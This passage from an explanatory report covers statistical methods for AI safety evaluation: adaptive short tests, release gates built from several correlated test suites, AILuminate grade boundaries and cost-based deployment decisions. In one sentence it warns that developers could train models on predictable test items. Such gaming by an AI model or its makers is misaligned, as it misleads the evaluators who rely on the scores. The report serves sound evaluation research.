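| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology part | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

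Using six items instead of 5,694 reduces the number of items by 99.9%, and the reductions on the next four benchmarks were between 80% and 96%. But random selection did just as well on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items. Choosing the items with the highest total information was sometimes worse than choosing at random. On Anthropic Red Team, the 51 items with the highest total information gave a correlation of 0.68.

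Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar advantage for very short tests. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. Model rankings from the adaptive items had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-test rankings, even though the adaptive tests used 97% to 99% fewer items. With 25 items, the error was only 4% to 21% lower than with random items. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection at estimating the full score on five of the eight benchmarks.

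Their three fixed 25-item tests, one for each factor in the previous section, also beat random tests of the same length. The rank correlations were 0.94 versus 0.90 for refusal strictness, 0.83 versus 0.67 for truthfulness and 0.89 versus 0.87 for contextual harm.

Random selection probably catches up with adaptive selection because few items are highly discriminating. Spagliardi and colleagues give this explanation for AIR-Bench, where the methods converged at about 50 items. An adaptive test uses up the best items quickly and then has to run ordinary ones, while a longer random test includes some of the best items by chance.

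The savings don't account for the work of estimating the item parameters, which took 467,000 marks from 82 models for AIR-Bench. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 70 models must be tested before their adaptive method saves more work than it took to set up. Adaptive testing therefore suits a developer who tests every version of a model during training much better than a buyer who wants to compare two finished models once.

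### What a high rank correlation can hide

A short test can put many close pairs of models in the wrong order even when its rank correlation is above 0.9. If it ranks ten models and swaps first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list, every model is one place out, but the rank correlation is still 0.94.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' full scores must be for a short test to order them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten items, no selection method reached that rate for models 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among models with 8 billion parameters, which tend to have similar scores, 51% of pairs were unlikely to keep their order on a 25-item test. Ordering similar models often took as many as 250 items, and at that length random selection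 was competitive with the other selection methods.

These were tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the problem is likely to be worse for two release candidates that each pass 99% of a safety suite. The full benchmark may not show which of them is safer, and a short test that reproduces its ranking would only reproduce the same chance differences.

Most random subsets estimate the full scores well, but Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that a few are far off. Models tend to fail the same items, so an unusually hard subset lowers all their scores together. Suppose every model passes 90% of 1,000 items, and any two models' pass-fail marks have a correlation of 0.4. For a random subset of 100 items, the error shared by all the models has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and testing more models does not reduce it.

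A shared error matters more for certification than for comparison, because it can push every model over or under a limit without changing their order. To reduce this error, Ling and colleagues run a few inexpensive models on a large pool of items, draw many random subsets, and keep the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. Across 44 text benchmarks, with 10% of the items, this lowered the average error from 3.2 points to 2.7.

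### Items for ranking and items for a cut-off

To rank a varied group of models, a test needs items with a wide range of difficulties, because an item separates only models whose abilities are near its difficulty. It also makes sense to use more items on pairs of models with similar abilities. Balkır and colleagues' method keeps testing models that are next to each other in the ranking until their order reaches 95% confidence or the budget runs out, and it reports unresolved pairs as ties. On tasks such as translation and summarising, which had graded scores instead of pass-fail marks, the method used 2% of the items and correctly ordered 99% of the pairs that reached 95% confidence. But it reported 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% for the full tests.

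Balkır and colleagues also used nine measures to rank three models from developers whose models were not used to choose the items. A fixed test ranked the three perfectly on five measures but got most pairs wrong on two, both based on TruthfulQA, and an evaluator could not have detected the problem from the test's results. The adaptive method did much better on those two, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.87 against −0.27 and −0.33 for the fixed test, and its average across all nine was also higher. Evaluators should therefore be wary of using a fixed short test on a model from a new developer.

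The best items for deciding whether a model passes a limit are usually those that give the most information at the limit, not at the model's estimated ability, because it doesn't matter how far above the limit the model is. *A pre-rule for the sequential probability ratio test* cites a finding that choosing items this way reduces the number needed for the same accuracy by about 16.7%.

The sequential probability ratio test is a common way to decide when to stop testing. It compares an ability slightly above the cut-off with one slightly below, and multiplies the likelihood ratios of the results until the product favours one ability strongly enough. If all the items have a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty exactly at the cut-off, and the two abilities are half a unit on either side, a model passes 73% of the time at the higher ability and 27% at the lower. Each pass then multiplies the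 odds that the model has the higher ability by 2.7, and each fail divides them by 2.7. If the evaluator stops when the odds have changed by a factor of 20, the test ends once the numbers of passes and fails differ by three. This takes about four items on average for a model one unit above the cut-off, and nine for a model exactly at the cut-off.

Real safety tests can rarely be this short, because their limits are set as failure rates rather than abilities. In the invented suite of 1,000 easy items, a failure rate of 1% corresponds to an ability of 1.6. An item with a difficulty of 1.6 would be much harder than anything in the suite. Results on such items could show whether the model meets the limit on the easy ones only if the fitted curves are accurate for failures too rare to check. Running a large random sample of the original items and calculating a confidence bound is safer for certification.

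### Items that almost every model passes

Some items are worth running even though they barely help to rank models. Suppose an item asks for working instructions for a nerve agent, and has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −5. A model with an ability of 0 passes it 99.3% of the time, so its information is 0.0066. The sharp item from the first table gives as much information as 150 of these. An adaptive test would run the nerve agent item near the end, if at all, because the formula for information doesn't include how much harm a failure would cause.

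Selection removes any item that every model passes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues excluded items with no variation between models. Together with unanswered items, these came to 188 of 5,255. Before choosing their fixed tests, Spagliardi and colleagues dropped items whose marks had a variance of 0.01 or less. With fewer than 99 models, a single failure raises the variance above 0.01, so the rule removes exactly the items on which all the models agree.

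Dropping these items doesn't change the ranking of the models already tested. But the next candidate might be the first to fail one, for example because further training weakened its refusals. A short test that left out the nerve agent request would miss a failure on it, and the candidate could still rank highly.

An item of this kind is worth keeping if one confirmed failure would be enough to delay a release. It is worth dropping if a failure would be no worse than a failure on the other items, or if the item only rewords a request already in the test. It is better to run each one several times, since users can retry. It is also better to report any failures separately, because a single failure on the nerve agent item, averaged with 1,000 other marks, would lower the pass rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

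Human exams already have a way to protect such items. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* describes using content rules to determine which items are eligible, then choosing among those by information. A safety evaluator could similarly give every model all the grave items and choose the rest by information.

Selecting informative items also makes a test easier to game. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers who can predict a test's items could train their models on those items instead of improving the models generally. A fixed test of 25 items is particularly at risk, so evaluators should keep the items private or replace them regularly.

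### Faults that a short test inherits

All the rank correlations above measure how well a short test reproduces a longer one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that these correlations don't show that the full benchmark predicts safety in use, or that the chosen items will stay informative for future models. For instance, a model could still get a good safety score on a 78-item version of WMDP because it knows no biology.

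Selection can even make a fault in the full test worse. Suppose a judge mistakes one developer's style of refusal for harm on a tenth of the items, and that developer's models already rank low for other reasons. Those items would separate high-ranking models from low-ranking ones very well, so they could make up far more than a tenth of the short test.

Correcting the full benchmark before shortening it is therefore worthwhile. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight of their benchmarks, 25 random items reproduced the models' order with a correlation of 0.65. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that it no longer cancelled out the tests of harmful requests, raised this to 0.82. This improved the correlation more than replacing random selection with any of the other methods they tried.

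## How many tests a model should have to pass before release

Developers usually run several test suites before a release, and each suite can produce a pass-fail verdict. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%, and a model passes a 500-item suite if it fails at most five items. By chance, a model with a true failure rate of 1.4% would wrongly pass the suite about 30% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.5% would wrongly fail it about 4% of the time. Because any single suite can give the wrong verdict, the developer has to decide how many suites a model must pass.

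A release gate clears a model that passes at least r of k tests. In this section, a test means a whole suite with one verdict. A test's miss rate, m, is the probability that an unacceptable model passes it. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that an acceptable model fails it. Pollanen judges a gate by its precision, the share of cleared models that are acceptable, and its sensitivity, the share of acceptable models that it clears.

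### Precision and sensitivity with independent tests

Let a be the share of acceptable models in the pool, s the gate's sensitivity, and q the probability that the gate clears an unacceptable model. Bayes' rule then gives

precision = a × s / [a × s + (1 − a) × q]

If a model has to pass all k tests and the tests err independently, an acceptable model passes with probability s = (1 − f)<sup>k</sup> and an unacceptable one with probability q = m<sup>k</sup>. Pollanen's main example is a pool of 10 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable models, with a miss rate m of 30% and a false-alarm rate f of 5%. With eight tests, s is 0.95<sup>8</sup> = 0.663, so 6.63 of the 10 acceptable models pass on average. q is 0.3<sup>8</sup> = 0.000066, so 0.066 of the 1,000 unacceptable models also pass on average. The precision is 6.63 / (6.63 + 0.066), or 99.0%. With seven tests, it would be 97.0%.

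A gate that allows one failure also clears models that pass exactly seven of the eight tests. An unacceptable model passes exactly seven with probability 8 × 0.3<sup>7</sup> × 0.7 = 0.0012, and an acceptable one with probability 8 × 0.95<sup>7</sup> × 0.05 = 0.28.

| Gate | Acceptable models cleared, of 10 | Unacceptable models cleared, of 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 6.6 | 0.07 | 99% |
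| 7 of 8 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 88% |
| 6 of 8 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 47% |

Precision falls this quickly because unacceptable models outnumber acceptable ones by 100 to 1. If half the pool were acceptable, the 6-of-8 gate would have a precision of about 99%. A developer therefore can't work out a gate's precision from the quality of its tests alone.

With more independent tests, a developer can have both high precision and high sensitivity. In Pollanen's example, requiring a model to pass 15 of 20 tests gives 99% precision and keeps nearly every acceptable model, as does requiring 41 of 80. In a long series of tests, acceptable models pass close to 95% and unacceptable models close to 30%, so a wide range of thresholds can separate them.

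### Tests that share a blind spot

The errors of real tests are often correlated. Two suites may use the same judge or similar prompts, so if one misses a flaw, the other probably will too. Larger suites don't solve this, because extra items reduce the random errors in each verdict but not the errors the suites share.

Pollanen represents the shared errors with one hidden number for each model, θ, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The model's score on each test is

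√ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε

where ε is a new standard normal draw for every test. The model passes if its score is above a cut-off. Acceptable and unacceptable models have different cut-offs, chosen to give each test its false-alarm rate and miss rate. For an unacceptable model, θ measures how well its flaw hides from the tests. For an acceptable one, it measures how clearly the tests recognise that the model is good. The latent correlation, ρ, is the correlation between scores on any two tests among models of the same class.

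At a latent correlation of 0.5, an unacceptable model with a θ of 0 passes each test 23% of the time and has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of passing eight in a row. An unacceptable model with a θ of 2 passes each test 90% of the time and has a 41% chance of passing all eight. About 23 of the 1,000 unacceptable models have a θ of at least 2. Averaging over all values of θ gives the probability that a model of each class passes a gate.

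The table shows how many tests a pass-all gate needs in the same example, and the share of acceptable models it keeps.

| Latent correlation | Tests for 90% precision | Acceptable models kept | Tests for 99% precision | Acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 74% | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 66% | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 60% | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 41% | 377 | 18% |
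| 0.5 | 272 | 32% | 5,182 | 10% |

Under this model, a developer can bring a pass-all gate to any precision short of 100% by adding enough tests of the same kind. But the share of acceptable models that pass shrinks towards zero, because each new test is another chance for a false alarm.

Allowing some failures helps much less when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.1, requiring a model to pass 64 of 80 tests gives 99% precision and keeps 99% of the acceptable models. At 0.3, only requiring all 80 passes gives 99% precision, and that keeps 28% of the acceptable models.

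Pollanen warns that a single "effective number" of independent tests generally can't match both error rates of a set of correlated tests. Evaluators sometimes use such a number for related prompts within one test. With 20 tests and a correlation of 0.3, a pass-all gate clears 0.094% of unacceptable models and 55.5% of acceptable ones. It would take about six independent tests to match the first figure and between 11 and 12 to match the second.

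### Why a stricter gate is usually more precise

Raising the required number of passes from r to r + 1 removes the models that passed exactly r tests. This improves precision if those models are less likely to be acceptable than the models that passed more. That is always true if the tests are independent and an acceptable model is more likely to pass each test than an unacceptable one. In the example, turning one fail into a pass multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by (0.95 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.3), or about 44.

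Pollanen proves that the same holds for correlated tests if acceptable and unacceptable models have the same latent correlation. Each model has an underlying chance of passing any test, which depends on its θ. The higher this chance, the more common it is among acceptable models relative to unacceptable ones, and every extra pass is evidence of a higher chance.

The proof can fail if the correlations differ. As an extreme case, suppose the tests err independently on acceptable models, but 30% of unacceptable models have a flaw that none of the tests detect and the rest fail every test. With 80 tests and the same pool as before, a gate of 70 out of 80 clears nearly all 10 acceptable models and about 300 unacceptable ones, for a precision of 3%. A pass-all gate clears the same 300 but only 1.7% of the acceptable models, so its precision is about 0.06%, and a perfect record in this pool is evidence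 that a model is unacceptable.

A stricter gate may improve precision too little to justify the acceptable models it rejects. With 20 independent tests, precision rounds to 100.0% whether a model must pass at least 17, 18, 19 or all 20, but the share of acceptable models kept falls from 98% at 17 to 36% at 20. A developer who looked only at precision would require all 20 passes.

Pollanen's rule is to choose the most lenient gate that meets the precision target. Any model that passes 12 tests has also passed 11, so a stricter gate never lets through an acceptable model that a more lenient one rejects. The most lenient gate that meets the target therefore keeps the most acceptable models, whether or not the two correlations are equal. If no gate meets the target, the developer has to improve the tests or openly accept a lower target.

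### A wrong guess about correlation

In Pollanen's worked example, a team has 500 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and expects 10 to be acceptable. It has 12 tests with the same error rates as before and assumes a latent correlation of 0.2. The table compares the results the team expects with those it would get if the correlation were really 0.4. A false release is an unacceptable checkpoint that passes the gate.

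| Gate | Kept at 0.2 | Precision at 0.2 | False releases at 0.2 | Kept at 0.4 | Precision at 0.4 | False releases at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 62% | 94% | 0.4 | 69% | 62% | 4.3 |
| 11 of 12 | 86% | 79% | 2.3 | 86% | 40% | 12.8 |
| 10 of 12 | 95% | 57% | 7.2 | 93% | 27% | 25.7 |

No gate reaches 99% precision, even under the team's assumed correlation. Under that assumption, a gate that requires a model to pass all 12 tests has 94% precision. If the team uses this gate, its error about the correlation raises the expected number of false releases from 0.4 to 4.3 and lowers precision by 32 percentage points. That drop is about twice as large as the one from relaxing the gate to 11 out of 12 with the correct correlation.

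The team might not notice if the correlation were 0.4 instead of 0.2. It would expect about seven checkpoints to pass the gate at 0.2 and about 11 at 0.4, but a training run that produced more good checkpoints than usual could also lead to 11. Adding tests would not be a safe fix either, because a pass-all gate needs 22 tests for 99% precision at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4.

The precision in these tables applies to a checkpoint drawn at random before testing that then clears the gate, not to one the team picks from the cleared group. If the team picks the most capable one, and flaws are harder to detect in more capable checkpoints, its choice could be less likely to be acceptable than the average cleared checkpoint.

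### Labelled data for a real gate

All of these figures come from a statistical model with invented error rates, not from a real release process. The model also assumes that every test has the same error rates and that one hidden factor explains all the shared errors. Real test suites may fall into several groups that miss different problems.

To use the calculation, a developer needs to know the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, the correlation and the share of acceptable models in the pool. Estimating the first three requires models that someone has labelled acceptable or unacceptable by a method other than the tests, such as a long expert review. If that method is only a proxy for acceptability, the developer also needs evidence that the proxy is good. The labelled models usually can't be used to estimate the share of acceptable models in the pool, because a developer would probably collect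 acceptable and unacceptable models separately.

A public leaderboard can't supply these inputs, because it has no such labels. It also mixes good and bad models, which creates a correlation between tests even if their errors are unrelated. If half the models are acceptable, the results of two tests with independent errors, a 30% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a correlation of 0.45, because good models tend to pass both tests and bad ones tend to fail both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but this can't serve as ρ because it also comes from a mixed pool.

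A developer without good estimates can try a range of plausible values and look for a gate that meets the target for all of them. This shows how much the choice of gate depends on those values, but it doesn't guarantee that the gate will meet the target unless there is evidence that the true values are in the range.

The developer can also test the gate directly on labelled models instead of modelling it. If the gate clears none of N unacceptable models, the clean-record formula gives an upper bound on q, the chance that it clears an unacceptable model. A similar calculation on acceptable models gives a lower bound on s, the chance that it clears an acceptable one. Bayes' rule then turns the two bounds into a lower bound on precision. To choose among several gates with the same data, the developer has to fix the shortlist beforehand and make each bound more cautious.

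Validating a gate takes a huge amount of data when acceptable models are rare. If there are 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one and the shortlist has 20 gates, Pollanen calculates that a gate would have to reject about 221,000 unacceptable models without a mistake to show 99% precision with 95% confidence. This assumes the developer has already shown that the gate accepts at least 30% of acceptable models. If it accepts only 9.7%, the number rises to about 682,000. The models must be independent examples, and checkpoints from one training run may not be.

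No developer is likely to have that many labelled models. But the same formula gives about 20,000 for a target of 90% precision, and about 2,200 if the target stays at 99% and half the pool is acceptable. Removing obviously bad candidates before testing could therefore help. The bad ones that remain may be harder for the tests to catch, though, so the developer would have to validate the gate on models screened the same way.

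### Noisy signs and separate requirements

Allowing a model to fail some tests makes sense only if all the tests are imperfect signs of the same property. If three suites measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and it fails one, the failure may be a false alarm, and the other two results are evidence of whether it is. If one suite tests whether a model helps with nerve agents and another tests privacy, a good privacy result is not evidence that the model is safe on nerve agents. Pollanen therefore excludes mandatory requirements from the r-of-k rule and puts them in separate checks that a model must pass.

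Counting passes across tests that measure different things can lead to bad release decisions. A rule requiring three passes out of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and OR-Bench-Hard would approve a program that refused everything, because only OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal. It could also reject a model that answered harmless requests well but narrowly failed two of the refusal tests.

A better design groups the tests by requirement, allows some failures within each group and requires the model to pass every group. The Chinese standard described in the first section sets separate limits on refusing too little and refusing too much, so a good result on one can't make up for a failure on the other.

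Separate requirements also reject some acceptable models. If each of five groups of tests passes 95% of acceptable models, and the groups' errors are independent, only about 77% of acceptable models will pass all five. So it is worth keeping the list of mandatory requirements short and using several good tests for each one.

A confirmed severe failure should block release on its own, outside the r-of-k count. The r-of-k rule allows some failures because some of them are test errors. Once an expert has read a response and confirmed that it contains working instructions for a nerve agent, the failure can't be a test error, however many other suites the model passes.

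### Grades and the models near their boundaries

A test's verdict usually depends on how a failure rate compares with a threshold. AILuminate uses four thresholds to sort systems into five grades. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) write in *AILUMINATE* that the overall grade should help nontechnical users answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release a system. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level for a general-purpose chatbot, so the obvious release requirement is a grade of at least "Good".

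The limit for "Excellent" is fixed, and the other boundaries are multiples of the reference system's failure rate, which works out to about 15.4% in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

| Grade | Rate relative to the reference | Share of responses that violate the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 7.7% to 23.1% |
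| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | Over 3 times | Over 46.3% |

A system that fails 8% of the time and one that fails 23% of the time are both rated "Good", although the second fails almost three times as often. A system that fails 24% of the time is rated only "Fair", although it is almost as safe as the one that fails 23% of the time.

Chance can also change a system's grade. In this version, MLCommons calculates the ordinary safety score from 1,200 prompts. A system with a true failure rate of 22% deserves "Good", but the standard error at that rate is 1.2 percentage points, so the system would be graded "Fair" about 18% of the time.

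The problem grows if a developer requires "Good" on every hazard. The official AILuminate test has 1,000 hidden prompts for each of 12 hazards and also gives a grade for each hazard. If the same boundary applied to every hazard, a system with a true rate of 22% on all 12 would have about a 20% chance of missing "Good" on each one, and only about a 7% chance of getting "Good" on all 12.

Judge errors may matter more than chance. Ghosh and colleagues consider them the largest source of error they have observed, and say that a result's error band can span several grades. They designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags relatively many acceptable responses. They argue that these false flags affect the grades much less because the judge evaluates the reference system the same way.

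That argument is only partly right, because adding equal numbers of false alarms to two failure rates pulls their ratio towards 1. Suppose the judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses. If the reference has a true rate of 10%, its observed rate is 14%. A system with a true rate of 4% has an observed rate of 8.6%, so its ratio to the reference rises from 0.4 to 0.61 and its grade drops from "Very Good" to "Good". For a system with a true rate of 16%, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.39 and the grade rises from "Fair" to "Good".

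The boundary for "Excellent" is fixed, so comparison with the reference does not offset the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of acceptable responses, even a system that never violated the standard would usually miss the grade. No system had earned it in either AILuminate v1.0 or the jailbreak version.

Relative boundaries also move with the reference. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would make the grades stricter. If its failure rate fell from 15.4% to 12%, a system that still failed 20% of the time would drop from "Good" to "Fair" without having changed. A weak reference makes the grades more lenient. In an unfinished Chinese version, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, the boundary between "Good" and "Fair" for prompts about indiscriminate weapons is 89.5%, so a system could give violating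 answers to 89 of every 100 such prompts and still be "Good". For nine of the 12 hazards, the boundary for "Poor", three times the reference rate, is at least 100%, so practically no system could be graded "Poor".

Published grades for the same model can differ between versions and reports. Gemma 2 9b is "Very Good" on MLCommons' English list and "Good" on its French one. Mistral Large with output moderation is "Good" on the English list, but Stanford HAI reports "very good" for Mistral Large with guardrails. The grades alone can't show whether the system behaved differently, the reference changed, or the result was close to a grade boundary.

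A developer who uses grades to decide whether to release a model should also check the failure rate and its margin of error. If that margin includes a grade boundary, running more prompts will reduce random error but not the judge's errors. For severe harms such as help with weapons, a fixed limit on the failure rate is a better requirement than a grade, because the limit stays just as strict when the reference system is unsafe.

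## Choosing a deployment when mistakes have different costs

With flat priors, candidate A has about a 94% chance of being safer than candidate B. That probability alone doesn't determine which model to release, because B is more useful and a failure could be trivial or disastrous. The developer can release either model, with or without restrictions, test further, or release nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly treats a deployment decision as a choice of whether, how and under what conditions to release a system.

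### Expected losses for A and B

Adding the flat prior's imaginary pass and failure to each record gives A an expected failure rate of 1/502, or about 0.002, and B a rate of 4/502, or about 0.008. If each failure costs C, B's failures cost about 0.006 × C more per use than A's, so B is the better choice only if its extra benefit per use is greater than that. If a failure costs $100, B's extra benefit has to be more than about 60 cents per use.

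A "use" here means a request of the kind in the suite. If only one in 10,000 real requests is of that kind, and B is more useful on all requests, B's extra benefit has to be only 0.006 cents per request.

The next table shows each option's benefit minus the expected cost of its failures, assuming a benefit per use of 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Adding a filter to B blocks 80% of its failures but lowers its benefit to 1.1.

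| Cost of one failure | Release A | Release B | Release B with the filter | Release nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.99 | −6.47 | −0.49 | 0 |

A has a better test record than B, but it isn't the best choice in any row. In the last row, B with the filter is the best of the three releases but would still do more harm than good.

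The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the flat prior, adds only half a pass and half a failure. It lowers A's expected failure rate to 0.5/501, or about 0.001, and B's to 3.5/501, or about 0.007. The gap is still 0.006, so the choice between A and B hardly depends on the prior. But A's rate halves, which heavily affects whether to deploy A at all. If a failure costs 1,000, A's net value rises from −0.99 to almost zero.

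Developers can also restrict who gets a model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the release of a model that helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws. Defenders have to build, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it, while attackers only need a working exploit. Releasing the model to everyone at once leaves the attackers' advantage in place, and withholding it leaves both sides with the previous model. Early access gives defenders a head start but delays the public release. It was the best policy under most of the capability estimates tested. Those estimates came from a panel of language models, so they are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be. In at least one real case, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 Firefox vulnerabilities before the model's public release.

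### Catastrophic harm and costs that don't add up

The calculation for A and B assumes that ten failures cost ten times as much as one. Suppose instead that only the first failure is costly, perhaps because a regulator then withdraws the product. The expected cost now depends on the chance of at least one failure, which over 1,000 uses with flat priors is 67% for A and 99% for B. B's expected cost exceeds A's by about a third of the cost of the first failure, compared with six times the cost of one failure when every failure costs the same.

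The prior also matters more here. Using the Jeffreys prior lowers A's chance of at least one failure from 67% to 42%. The expected failure rate alone is also not enough to calculate this chance. Treating A's rate as exactly 0.002 would give 86%, because it ignores the possibility that the true rate is much lower.

Expected loss can also hide catastrophic risks. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 units has the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing one unit, but the larger loss might be impossible to recover from. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) addresses this by letting an AI agent act on stored information only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of a large loss is below a separate cap.

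A developer could use the same two conditions to decide whether to release a model. The probability of the large loss is hard to estimate, because a clean record provides almost no evidence about very rare failures.

### Turning a cost ratio into a number of prompts

Kaur's release rule from the first section puts a cost on releasing an unsafe model, not on each failure. Let L be how many times worse that is than delaying an acceptable model. If the model has a probability P of being unsafe after the test, releasing it is the better choice when

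P × L ≤ 1 − P

Dividing both sides by L(1 − P) gives the rule's ceiling of 1/L on the odds after the test. Since those odds are the prior odds, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the likelihood ratio has to be at or below the threshold

τ = 1/(L × O₀)

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, so τ is 0.01. A clean record must then reduce those odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one fails 0.5% of the time, this takes the 915 passes given earlier.

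The first section used prior odds of 0.25 and a cost ratio of 20 for candidate A. These give a τ of 0.2, which requires 320 passes, so A's 500 were enough. With a cost ratio of 100, τ would be 0.04 and A would need 639 passes.

At a failure rate of 1%, doubling the cost ratio L adds only about 138 prompts, but a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many prompts. So a rough estimate is less of a problem for the cost ratio than for the failure rate.

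If L × O₀ is 1 or less, the rule releases the model without any test. A developer could reach that point by being optimistic about its own model, so Kaur recommends publishing L and O₀ with the results. Publishing them could also help get developers to apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as an unsolved problem. If two developers required different amounts of evidence, outsiders could see whether they disagreed about the costs or about the prior odds.

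### When another test is worth running

Another test is worth running only if at least one possible result would change the choice. The expected gain from better choices also has to outweigh the cost of the test and any delay.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being unacceptable. Releasing an acceptable model gains 1, releasing an unacceptable one loses L, and withholding the model gains nothing. The safety test passes 95% of acceptable models and 30% of unacceptable ones.

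Among 1,000 such models, 800 are acceptable and 200 are not. If L is 10, releasing them all would gain 800 and lose 2,000, so without a test, withholding them all is better. With the test, 760 acceptable and 60 unacceptable models pass. Releasing only the models that pass would gain 760 and lose 600, a net gain of 160, or 0.16 per model tested. The test is worth running if it costs less than 0.16 per model.

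| L | Best choice without the test | Choice after a pass | Choice after a fail | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Release | Release | Release | 0 |
| 1 | Release | Release | Withhold | 0.10 |
| 4 | Either | Release | Withhold | 0.52 |
| 10 | Withhold | Release | Withhold | 0.16 |
| 20 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | 0 |

The test has the same error rates in every row, but it is worthless in the first and last rows because no result would change the choice. It is most valuable when releasing and withholding look equally good before testing.

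A test that is worthless alone can still be useful in a series. If L is 20, one pass isn't enough to justify a release. But if the developer has a second test with the same error rates and independent errors, 722 acceptable and 18 unacceptable models would pass both. Releasing those models gains 722 and loses 360, so the pair of tests is worth 0.36 per model. Before rejecting a test as uninformative, a developer should consider which tests could follow it.

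When a failure costs 50, B without a filter is the best choice in the earlier table. Testing B on another 500 items would change that choice to B with the filter only if B failed at least seven of them. With a flat prior, the chance of this is about 17%.

### What further measurement gained in practice

In *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, Mansouri and Arai (2026) measured the gain from further testing on chemical and materials data. Choosing an AI deployment from safety tests is a similar problem, because in both cases the benchmark measures one property and the decision depends on another.

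Mansouri and Arai compared two decision rules on JARVIS, a materials dataset. The benchmark evidence was each material's predicted formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. The decision depended on its band gap, which affects how well it conducts electricity. Under the first rule, they went with the majority outcome among materials with similar predicted formation energies, and 20.3% of decisions were wrong. Under the second, more cautious rule, they decided immediately only if all the similar materials had the same outcome and otherwise obtained the actual band gap, and 0.128% of decisions were wrong.

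This improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the cautious rule decided only 2.46% of cases from the benchmark and measured the rest directly. A more useful result is that measuring prevented about one wrong decision for every five measurements, so it was worthwhile if each measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. In Tox21, a toxicology dataset, the rate of wrong decisions fell from 1.19% to 0.027%. There were few mistakes to prevent, so a measurement had to cost less than 1.18% as much as a wrong decision to be worthwhile.

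In a safety test, wrongly releasing a model and wrongly rejecting one usually have different costs. The highest price worth paying for each further measurement is then

(cost of a wrong release × wrong releases prevented + cost of a wrong rejection × wrong rejections prevented) / number of measurements

The choice of measurement also matters. In a separate test on 187 materials, adding a second kind of band-gap calculation settled 72.0% of cases, while adding a measurement similar to the original benchmark settled only 15.1%. A safety evaluator mainly worried about role-play should likewise expect to learn more from a few role-play items than from many additional direct requests.

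In all 50 random splits of the JARVIS data, the prediction model with the lowest benchmark error was different from the one that did best under the cautious rule.

### When one test is better for every decision-maker

The value of a test depends on the user's costs and prior odds, but some tests are better than others for everyone. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one test as more informative than another if, for every decision problem, any set of expected losses achievable with the second test is also achievable with the first.

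Blackwell proves that this holds whenever the first test's result can be used to imitate the second test. The imitation may use random numbers but no further information about the model. For example, someone with an accurate verdict can produce a less accurate one by reversing it one time in ten. Anyone with the accurate verdict can therefore do at least as well as someone with the less accurate one, whatever the costs of their mistakes.

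When a model is either acceptable or unacceptable, we can compare two tests using only their two error rates, as Blackwell showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). One pass-fail test is at least as good as another for everyone if its passes are at least as strong evidence that the model is acceptable and its fails are at least as strong evidence that it is unacceptable. The table compares the test from the previous example with two alternatives, again with a 20% chance that the model is unacceptable.

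| Test | Unacceptable models passed | Acceptable models failed | A pass multiplies the odds of "unacceptable" by | A fail multiplies them by | Value if L = 1 | Value if L = 10 |
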